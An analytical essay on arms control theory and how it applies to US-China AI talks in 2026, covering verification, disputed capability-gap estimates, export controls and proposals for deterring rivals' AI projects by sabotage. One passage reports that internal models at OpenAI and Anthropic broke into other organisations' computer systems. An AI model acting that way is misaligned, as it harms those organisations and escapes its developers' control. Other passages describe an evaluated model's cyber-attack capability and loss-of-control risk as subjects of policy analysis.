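In their model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. As an invented example that ignores how states discount future gains, suppose a secret weapons programme costs 2, has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period and would bring a gain of 100. Cheating then gains the state 8 on average. The watching state rewards compliance with concessions worth 20, which it withdraws if it catches the programme or the programme succeeds.

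If the watching state has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a programme that has not yet succeeded, a state that cheats expects to lose 5.6 in concessions. That is less than 8, so it will cheat. The chance of detection has to reach one in three before the state does better by complying. If satellites and spies can provide that chance of detection, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

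If they cannot, the state that might arm has to admit inspectors, which puts its safety at risk. Suppose a deal is worth 200 to the two states together, and the inspected state could get 88 by expelling the inspectors and then arming. The deal must give it at least 88, leaving at most 112 for the other side. A deal is still possible if the inspectors' information would make an attack or an arms race worth 105 to the other side. If the information would make it worth 130, no division of the 200 will satisfy both states, and the state that might arm will refuse to admit inspectors.

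In the model, rivals could always reach a deal if inspections revealed whether a state was complying and nothing else, however tempting it was to cheat. The other state would detect any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a treaty. Unequal power does not prevent a deal in the model, because the terms can reflect which side is stronger.

Relative power still matters indirectly. A weak state may have more to fear from inspectors, as Khrushchev did. It also matters how much cheating would change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on all nuclear weapons would need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance much more under a ban.

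They test the theory on three groups of cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily observe. They did not limit armies or air forces, because conscription and civilian aircraft factories could expand those quickly, and only inspectors could have verified compliance. Britain resisted inspection because it would have exposed British weakness. The Admiralty said that some of its stocks of war material had fallen to a "dangerously low level", and ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to help against Germany.

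Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared for his life and his government. Inspectors needed to see his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

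Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War talks with successful ones. They argue that the 1964 freeze failed and SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved in between. In the INF talks of 1981 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. American officials later decided they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn the secrets of American factories. In the second round, American officials proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were using secrecy mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

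Coe and Vaynman's use of failed talks is a strength, but neither of their comparisons isolates the effect of verification, because other things changed too. The Soviet Union caught up in missile launchers between 1964 and 1972. Between the two rounds of INF talks, American missiles arrived in Europe and Gorbachev came to power. His desire for a treaty may have led him to decide that inspections were safe.

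Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending better verification could have prevented.

The type of technology affects how severe this trade-off is. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. Governments have still agreed limits on ships, rockets and nuclear reactors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely in many places, and in each they may see secrets unrelated to the treaty.

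This argument helps explain which weapons governments limit, but it is less useful for explaining when they do so. Missile silos were as easy to distinguish from civilian buildings in 1964, when Moscow refused a freeze, as they were in 1972, when it accepted one.

### What governments want from a treaty

Studies that count arms control agreements usually treat them as having the same aim. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer distinguishes three aims and links each to a belief about what causes war. People who blame arms manufacturers and militarism want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward a surprise attack want stability, which may mean restricting some weapons and allowing others. Those who think certain governments are especially aggressive seek an advantage for more peaceful states through arms control.

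Relative power matters differently for each aim of arms control. A supporter of disarmament may welcome an unequal treaty as a first step. Someone who wants stability will ask whether either side could gain by striking first. It is possible that neither could, even if one has far more weapons than the other. A government that wants an advantage negotiates to improve its relative position.

It is less obvious why a rival would sign a treaty designed to put it at a disadvantage. Maurer collects several explanations from other scholars:

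- The rival may fail to see what the treaty will do.
- Its leader may need a success at home, as some observers believe Gorbachev did.
- Each side may gain something different. In 1922 Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten American tons, but the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan strong in its own region.
- The two sides may disagree about which of them the treaty will help in the long run.

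One official can also have more than one aim. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Maurer shows how such motives combined in the ABM Treaty, but he does not test which motive most often leads to agreements.

Domestic politics can also determine whether a government accepts a treaty. *Brakeman or booster?*, a comparison of 24 American decisions on arms control treaties from 1963 to 2021, links the decline of American arms control since the Cold War partly to the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate. It covers only one country, so it cannot show what Moscow would have accepted.

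### Colin Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between hostile states and becomes possible only as their political relations improve. Risse calls this Gray's "arms control paradox", meaning that states can get arms control only when they do not need it. Keith Payne also quotes Gray on this point in his foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026).

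Evidence from the later Cold War gives Gray's argument considerable support. The INF talks collapsed when relations were bad and succeeded as relations improved, and the large cuts in conventional forces came after the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. The test ban is harder for him to explain, because the superpowers signed it less than a year after they nearly went to war over Cuba.

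Gray's supporters could answer that relations had improved by the summer of 1963, but much of the evidence for this comes from the test-ban talks. The argument is circular unless historians can measure relations without using arms control as evidence. The INF Treaty is also hard to call unnecessary, because it led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles, many of which could have reached their targets within minutes.

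Risse's finding on external threats also counts against the paradox, because Gray would expect threatened countries to oppose arms control. But the finding is based on United Nations votes, and a government that votes for restraint in general may still refuse a treaty with its main enemy.

Dodge takes Gray's argument further. She reviews about a century of American arms control and concludes that Washington keeps its promises, while hostile governments break theirs whenever keeping them is inconvenient. She rejects the idea that negotiating by itself can improve political relations. Her examples show that violations are a serious problem, but she uses them to illustrate what she considers American mistakes, so they cannot show how often arms control fails.

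Lippert gives a more favourable count, judging about half of 37 European conventional arms control agreements since 1918 successful and only a third complete failures. Gray could still argue that the successful treaties lasted because neither side had much reason to break them.

### Few treaties and many simultaneous changes

All these researchers have few cases to work with. Before the Soviet Union collapsed, it signed only five agreements with the United States that limited either country's nuclear missiles or missile defences. Negotiators built each round on the one before, so the agreements are not independent cases. A different decision by one leader could have changed the whole pattern.

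Researchers also know more about successful talks than failed ones. Even if the two sides were roughly equal whenever they signed a treaty, that alone would not show that parity helped, because they may have been equal just as often when talks failed. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, strategic parity held through both failures and successes.

All 29 of Lippert and Becker's cases are agreements that governments reached. Coe and Vaynman include failures, but they chose a few cases for close study rather than sampling from all negotiations. Talks that never began are even harder to count. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, observes that discussions of arms control focus on how rivals can prove compliance without helping each other's spies. He turns instead to research on why adversaries negotiate at all.

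The likely causes of SALT I also arrived together, so supporters of parity, verification and détente can all claim the agreement as evidence.

Cases in which parity and agreement did not occur together are more informative. The test ban succeeded despite a large American lead, the 1983 talks collapsed despite rough parity in long-range forces, and the treaty on conventional forces succeeded although the Warsaw Pact had started far ahead in tanks.

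Someone who knew only the military balance would probably have guessed wrong in all three cases. But verification and better relations cannot explain why the Soviet Union refused in 1971 to accept fewer missile-defence sites than the United States. Satellites could have monitored an unequal limit just as well, and relations were already improving.

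## Strength first or parity first: the dispute over AI talks with China

In 2026 American analysts began to argue about AI talks with China in much the same terms as Acheson and his critics had used about the Soviet Union. American companies build the most capable AI models, and the US government restricts sales to China of the advanced chips that such models need. On 7 April Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown security flaws in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls this the turning point in the effort to restart official talks.

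### What the two governments have agreed so far

The Biden administration held one official AI meeting with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Washington sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (Economist, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who say the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its chip controls.

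The two countries' leaders have since made several statements on AI. The table separates what both governments have stated from what only one side has described.

| Occasion | Stated by both governments | Described by one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026 | They will hold a dialogue on AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: a "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
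| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | They will set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks by November | |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new commitment on AI | Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI |

Even the statements both governments made are not treaties. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that in 2024 neither country made its restraint on nuclear weapons depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated only when and where to announce their restraint. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything on AI in Beijing in May 2026.

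The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, in talks that left out chip controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). A White House fact sheet then announced the channel and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred term for AI (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel in its own statement (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

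Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would call for a warning. In mid-November they still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow through.

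The Shenzhen understanding is much less certain. The day after the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said in the interview that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version is much narrower, because it would let an AI system choose individual targets once a person had ordered the operation. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports only Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

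### Widen the lead, or wait for China to catch up

Chris McGuire makes the case for strength first in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations before the Beijing summit. He argued that Chinese leaders worried more about falling further behind than about what terrorists might do with AI. He estimated that China was about eight months behind and thought its leaders still expected to catch up. He therefore expected them to use talks to seek American technology and to refuse any limit that slowed them down.

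McGuire recommended confining the talks to safety and pairing them with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls, which he thought could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He argued that once Chinese leaders saw a wide and growing gap and felt threatened by American AI, they would want to negotiate to get even modest limits on it. He thought they would also be more likely to comply, because they would fear that superior American models could catch them cheating.

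The Trump administration has partly followed this course. It kept chip controls out of the September talks and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, including for Chinese companies that rent computing power in overseas data centres. But it still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, to China.

McGuire's plan follows the same order of steps as Acheson's, but it relies on a lead in the technology under negotiation. NSC-68 judged such a lead insufficient in 1950 and called for stronger allies and armies as well. McGuire doesn't say how large a lead would be enough, or which limits on its own AI Washington should then offer. An American government with a two-year lead might see even less reason to offer any, which was the main objection of Acheson's critics.

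To explain why China distrusts arms control, McGuire argues that its leaders have had no experience like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear talks produced nothing of substance until the crisis gave both governments a shared sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe. Nine months later they had signed the test ban and an agreement on a crisis hotline.

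This history gives little support to McGuire's plan to widen the American lead in AI. In this account, the breakthrough came from the Cuban missile crisis, not from the American nuclear lead. Even the crisis doesn't fully explain it, because Khrushchev kept rejecting a limited test ban for months afterward. The Soviet Union also signed while it still hoped to catch up, whereas McGuire says no effective agreement with China is possible while China has that hope. The test ban left Moscow free to keep trying, and China might likewise accept narrow limits that did not stop it from catching up. Moscow's refusal of the freeze proposed in 1964 better supports McGuire's doubts about stricter limits.

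Gorbachev is a better precedent for McGuire's plan because he expected the Soviet Union to lose a longer race. But he thought it was safe to stop competing. McGuire wants Chinese leaders to see American AI as a profound threat to their security, and a government that feels threatened may decide that stopping is too dangerous.

*Before parity*, an essay from the month before the Beijing summit, raises a similar worry: the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has for sabotage. Taking the Soviet Union as its guide, the essay holds that a credible conversation about controlling AI "will not be possible until Beijing holds comparable capabilities". Meanwhile, it recommends that the United States restrain itself in using its lead and take limited steps with China:

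- Both countries would refrain from targeting civilian infrastructure.
- When a new model crossed an agreed threshold of capability, there would be a pause to let others repair their defences. China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook the American ones.
- In exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to look for flaws in the software of selected Chinese companies.
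- Both governments would try to keep the most dangerous AI out of the hands of non-state actors.

The essay's reading of history fits SALT I but not the test ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its proposal for a pause does not require parity either. An American government that expected to lose its lead would have good reason to accept the proposed rule now, because the rule would later restrain China. The essay also predicts that Washington will tighten chip controls to delay China's progress. By the essay's own reasoning, this would also delay serious talks.

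### Is there anything to negotiate?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose any agreement to limit AI. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, because the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it while American law held American companies to it. They also argue that a treaty would help China catch up in the most advanced models and chips by slowing everyone else down. Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing power and expertise. They think that with good enforcement, the West could keep its hold on these for close to ten years.

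McGuire also wants tighter export controls, but he disagrees with Dodge and Hochberg about what China wants. They say it has a "strong preference" for international arms control on AI, while he says it is extremely sceptical of arms control. Both are partly right, since the Economist reports that China has publicly supported global rules for AI but has resisted detailed discussions with the United States.

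Dodge and Hochberg also argue that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles. The same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein, with no change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Anthropic's own model, Claude, largely wrote this part of the article. The argument is consistent with Vaynman and Volpe's research on technology with both civilian and military uses. But it applies only to limits that need inspection, and an incident channel does not. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that export controls are hard to enforce too, since chips are smuggled and Chinese organisations use restricted ones through cloud services.

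MacCarthy and Schonander also think arms control is the wrong model for the talks, but they favour holding them. They propose regular meetings at which government specialists from both countries would compare ways of testing models and making them safer. They would focus on a few dangers, such as AI that helps people attack computer networks or build biological weapons. Neither country would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The agenda would exclude chip controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

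Which country is ahead matters much less if neither has to give anything up. The 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests, a technical exchange of this kind, led to negotiations but left the political disputes over inspection unsettled. Even a purely technical exchange on AI could affect the competition. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told the Economist that data for monitoring AI safety is hard to distinguish from information that helps developers build better AI.

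### Military AI or the pace of development

*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, proposes starting talks with the armed forces. Experts from both countries would work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, then move on to conventional weapons. They might discuss what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's. Stokes and Remler acknowledge that China has a poor record of keeping agreements, including one on cybersecurity in 2015. But they think the United States can negotiate with confidence now, partly because its forces have used AI in combat and China's military AI is untested. Like Kennan in 1948, they want to negotiate from strength and believe their side is already strong enough.

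McGuire doubted that talks on military AI could achieve much. He thought nuclear weapons were probably "a class of one", the only military field in which both governments would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. If Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding correctly, the two leaders have gone further than McGuire expected. But either military could keep a promise to involve a person somewhere in a major operation without giving up much.

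*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, is the most ambitious of the three proposals for cooperation. Before the September talks, the think tank urged officials to discuss slowing AI development itself, because people might lose control of the most advanced models. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, and the think tank suggested that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on OpenAI's case. It also wanted both governments to define a "genuine security threat" and publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. The September summit produced the emergency channel the think tank had asked for, but neither government has announced a definition of the threats that would justify slowing down.

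The Center for American Progress argues that this kind of cooperation requires self-interest rather than trust. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the Party probably worries most about a reckless American company. Schelling and his colleagues reasoned the same way about nuclear war.

But relative power matters much more to an agreement to slow down than to the technical exchange MacCarthy and Schonander propose. A limit on both countries' models could preserve the American lead, while a limit on only the most advanced models would let China close the gap. Each government would also need evidence that the other was complying. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

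### How China sees negotiating from behind

Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country, Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Economist. In the nineteenth century, stronger powers forced China to sign what it calls the "unequal treaties", and this history has made officials wary of deals that could slow China's development or keep it in second place. Some Chinese commentators also suspect that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets. Soviet leaders had similar fears about inspectors.

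Chinese officials and their advisers nonetheless say they want cooperation, and have not publicly made parity a condition. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol in April 2026 that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow its development. After the May summit, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted lasting dialogue and a shared understanding of "bottom lines" rather than immediate breakthroughs. Some Americans doubt China's sincerity. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told the Economist that China's professed concern for safety was a performance meant to make the United States look bad.

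Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two principles for discussions with the United States. The first was that the two sides should begin by distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that before asking China to restrict its models, the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies by investigating firms such as Anthropic and submitting them to outside audits. Many observers took the post as a signal of China's official conditions.

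Both principles concern the purpose and fairness of the rules, so a weaker country could insist on them without first catching up. The Center for American Progress thinks the second is nearly met, because Washington has already restricted some American models more tightly than Chinese ones. But the first could be a serious obstacle, because Chinese officials could call almost any American request an attempt to hold China back.

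China also seeks recognition as an equal, as the Soviet Union did in the 1970s. In September the White House described a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Xi used the same words in Shenzhen. The United States can accept such wording without giving up any of its technological lead.

Gorbachev's unequal cuts, the Soviet precedent that best supports McGuire's plan, may make Chinese leaders less willing to cooperate. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. If China's leaders share this view, they will probably see Gorbachev's cuts as a mistake to avoid, even if China falls further behind.

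The two sides also make very different public forecasts of the competition. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, as Asia Times (2026) reported. In November Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips. Both sides have reason to exaggerate, but if their leaders hold these views, they are like the rivals in the earlier bargaining illustration whose forecasts differed too much for a deal. Tighter export controls would then make China readier to accept limits only if the controls convinced Chinese leaders that their country could not catch up.

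## Can a gap in AI capability serve as a basis for agreement?

When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated SALT I, each could count the other's launchers by satellite. American and Chinese negotiators working on an AI agreement would have no equivalent count. They would first have to agree on the size of the AI gap between their countries, and published estimates range from almost zero to most of a year.

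### Eight months, 2 per cent and 2.7 per cent

McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. Chinese developers have more computing power than China produces, because they also buy, rent and smuggle American chips. McGuire's other figure for the American lead, eight months, compares finished models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), also estimated a gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April. CAISI's method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success at the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 16 benchmarks (standard tests) to put all the models on one scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro had about the same estimated ability as OpenAI's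 GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

In DeepSeek's own published results, the same model looked level with American models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which developers could not easily prepare for. The gap varied by subject. In one mathematics test, DeepSeek V4 solved 97 per cent of the problems and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 solved 100 per cent. In a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 solved 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent.

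The 2.7 per cent gap in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes from Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points there and the best Chinese one 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, a lead of 39 points means voters prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap means little because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any votes. Voters comparing two answers also cannot tell which model is better at breaking into a network.

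Even scores from one testing company, Artificial Analysis, can support opposite conclusions about the gap in AI capability. In the first week of December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), both used the company's scores to compare Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka chose an index designed for comparisons over time, on which an American model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, chose the company's main index, on which Kimi scored 47 and Claude 65. Artificial Analysis had revised that index in October, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more non-public tests. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the harder tests exposed weaknesses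 that the older ones missed.

The table lists these figures alongside estimates from the research group Epoch AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Bloomberg Intelligence. NDTV reported the UK AISI estimates, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, cited those from Bloomberg Intelligence.

| American lead | Basis of comparison | Period | Source |
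|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | Votes on Arena | March 2026 | Stanford HAI |
| About 8 months | 16 benchmarks, some not public | April 2026 | CAISI |
| 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| 4 to 7 months | UK AISI study of Chinese open-weight models | 2026 | NDTV |
| About 3% | Bloomberg Intelligence report | October 2026 | China Daily |
| 93 days | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | December 2026 | Raschka |
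| 65 points to 47 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | December 2026 | Qi |

A lag measured in months can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same. Suppose American models improve by one unit a month and Chinese models are eight units behind, so the lag is eight months. If both countries then improve by two units a month, Chinese models stay eight units behind, but the lag falls to four months. UK AISI put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025 and at four to seven in 2026. Faster progress in both countries could account for part of that change.

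All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from the public in April, and Chinese companies can hold models back too. The true gap may therefore be wider or narrower than any of these figures, and each government knows much more about its own side's unreleased models than about the other's.

### Whether the gap will last

A single release can change estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November, according to a chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP. It was 5 points between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of a lead of six to 12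 months, and that Kimi K3 undercut those estimates. But Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself chose to publish, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026).

American policy can also widen or narrow the gap. Qi points out that export controls on chips increasingly affect the later stages of training too, in which a model repeatedly attempts software tasks and learns from the results. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, describes two possible worlds in 2028, one where tighter controls have preserved the American lead and one where inaction has let China catch up. Acheson wanted agreements to register existing facts, which is hard to do with a lead that depends on next year's export licences.

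Chinese developers may also owe part of their progress to distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of those stronger ones. According to Anthropic, four Chinese companies used some 49,000 fraudulent accounts for at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. SCSP cautions that these are the company's own allegations, and that it is impossible to tell from benchmark scores how much of the progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering.

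That uncertainty matters a great deal for any agreement to slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed. Today's gap in months doesn't answer this, because the result depends on what drives Chinese progress. If that progress depends heavily on American models and chips, an American slowdown would also slow China. If it comes mainly from Chinese talent, data and chips, China could overtake the United States.

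Moonshot, DeepSeek and others also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. Anyone can then download and run the models, and nobody can recall them. American developers benefit too, and have built products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. As long as companies keep publishing weights, a lead over China lasts roughly as long as it takes for much of the same capability to reach everyone else.

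AI may widen the gap by speeding up AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of this effect at Anthropic by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

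Suppose the American lead is worth eight months of progress at the old pace, and Chinese developers keep to that pace. If American companies double theirs, they will make 24 months' worth of progress in a year while the Chinese make 12, and the lead will grow to 20 months. At 1.1 times the old pace, the lead would grow to about nine months, and at 2.9 times to about 31. The estimated lag in released models did not widen like this for most of 2026, perhaps because Chinese developers also use AI in their research or learned from American models. Qi expects the leaders to extend their lead if they block distillation while using their best models internally, but accepts that the evidence does not yet show this happening.

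### Terms for a moving gap

In the earlier bargaining example, no deal was possible once the rivals' forecasts differed by more than they would save by not racing. A freeze on AI at today's levels would face this problem, because the Chinese and American governments could each think it favoured the other. A Chinese government that expects to catch up within a year would be giving up the equality it expects, and an American government that expects a two-year lead would be giving up most of that lead.

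The savings may also be smaller than they were for missiles. Missiles bring in no income, so a government that stops building them saves their whole cost. AI companies expect to profit from better models, and stopping would forgo that income. But racing also risks an accident or loss of control of a powerful system. The more seriously both governments take that risk, the more they gain by not racing, and the more their forecasts can differ without ruling out a deal.

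The parties would still have to agree on a measure, which the SALT I negotiators could not do even for bombers. A rule about the size of the AI gap would be even harder to apply, since the same model was two months behind by DeepSeek's tests and eight months behind by CAISI's.

Negotiators could avoid a dispute over who is ahead by tying duties to a level of capability, so that any company whose model reached it would have to take agreed precautions. The two governments would still have to agree on a test for that level. The leader would have to take the precautions first, so it would want confidence that its rival would follow the same rule later. The agreement would also need frequent revision because AI advances quickly. The SALT I limits on launchers ran for five years, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five years ago, in March 2023.

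### Is there such a thing as enough?

A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads. Dodge and Hochberg imply that AI has no point at which more capability adds little, because "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". If they are right, a country that accepts a limit on its AI capability is safe only while its rival does too, and even a small lead could be worth fighting over.

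Their claim is plausible for a contest between hackers and defenders, where whoever finds a flaw first has the advantage, but it is less convincing as a general rule. A repaired flaw stays repaired, however good the next attacker's model is. China's nuclear missiles also deter an attack regardless of whose AI writes better code, just as Soviet missiles allowed Gorbachev to give up tanks. An American lead in AI would weaken that deterrent if it helped locate Chinese submarines and mobile launchers or disable the systems that command them. Sufficiency in AI may therefore depend on whether nuclear forces can survive an attack aided by AI, and neither government can be sure of that in advance.

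Being behind does not make a model harmless, either. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which Kimi K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack. Despite the gap, American and Chinese models can already do some of the things that the two governments fear.

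### Sabotage as a substitute for parity

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes that AI powers already deter one another. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state far ahead in AI might dominate its rivals or lose control of its own system, and either outcome could threaten its rivals' survival. They therefore have reason to stop its project before it succeeds, by hacking it or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. A government that knows this should not expect its rivals to let it win a race for dominance. The paper recommends that governments make this deterrence more stable, for example by clarifying what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

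If this works, the weaker country does not need equal models, because it can block a rival's attempt to pull decisively ahead. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, while the weaker country here has to strike first, based on a guess about how close a project is to success. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found this hard to judge even with Anthropic's cooperation, and said the company had redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities were becoming harder to measure. A foreign intelligence service could easily attack too early or too late.

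Sabotage may also only delay a project. Engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and a finished model survives the loss of a data centre if another copy exists. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would risk a war, so the threat may not be believable. The threat of a covert cyberattack is more believable, but the attack may do less damage. A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide and disperse its projects, which would make any later agreement harder to check. The country with the better AI will probably be better at hacking and defence, so the two sides are unlikely to have an equal veto.

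Defenders of the idea can reply that uncertainty also deters, since no government can be sure its project would survive an attack. Both sides do share this danger, and it might persuade them to exchange information about large projects so that neither attacks by mistake, but it gives them no basis for deciding what limits to accept.

### What inspectors could count

Dodge and Hochberg object that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles (National Institute for Public Policy, Information Series No. 665). They call it a "category error" to try, because AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete through computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, none of which suits inspections or ceilings. McGuire, who has worked on arms control with Russia, also thinks any AI agreement with China would be impossible to verify.

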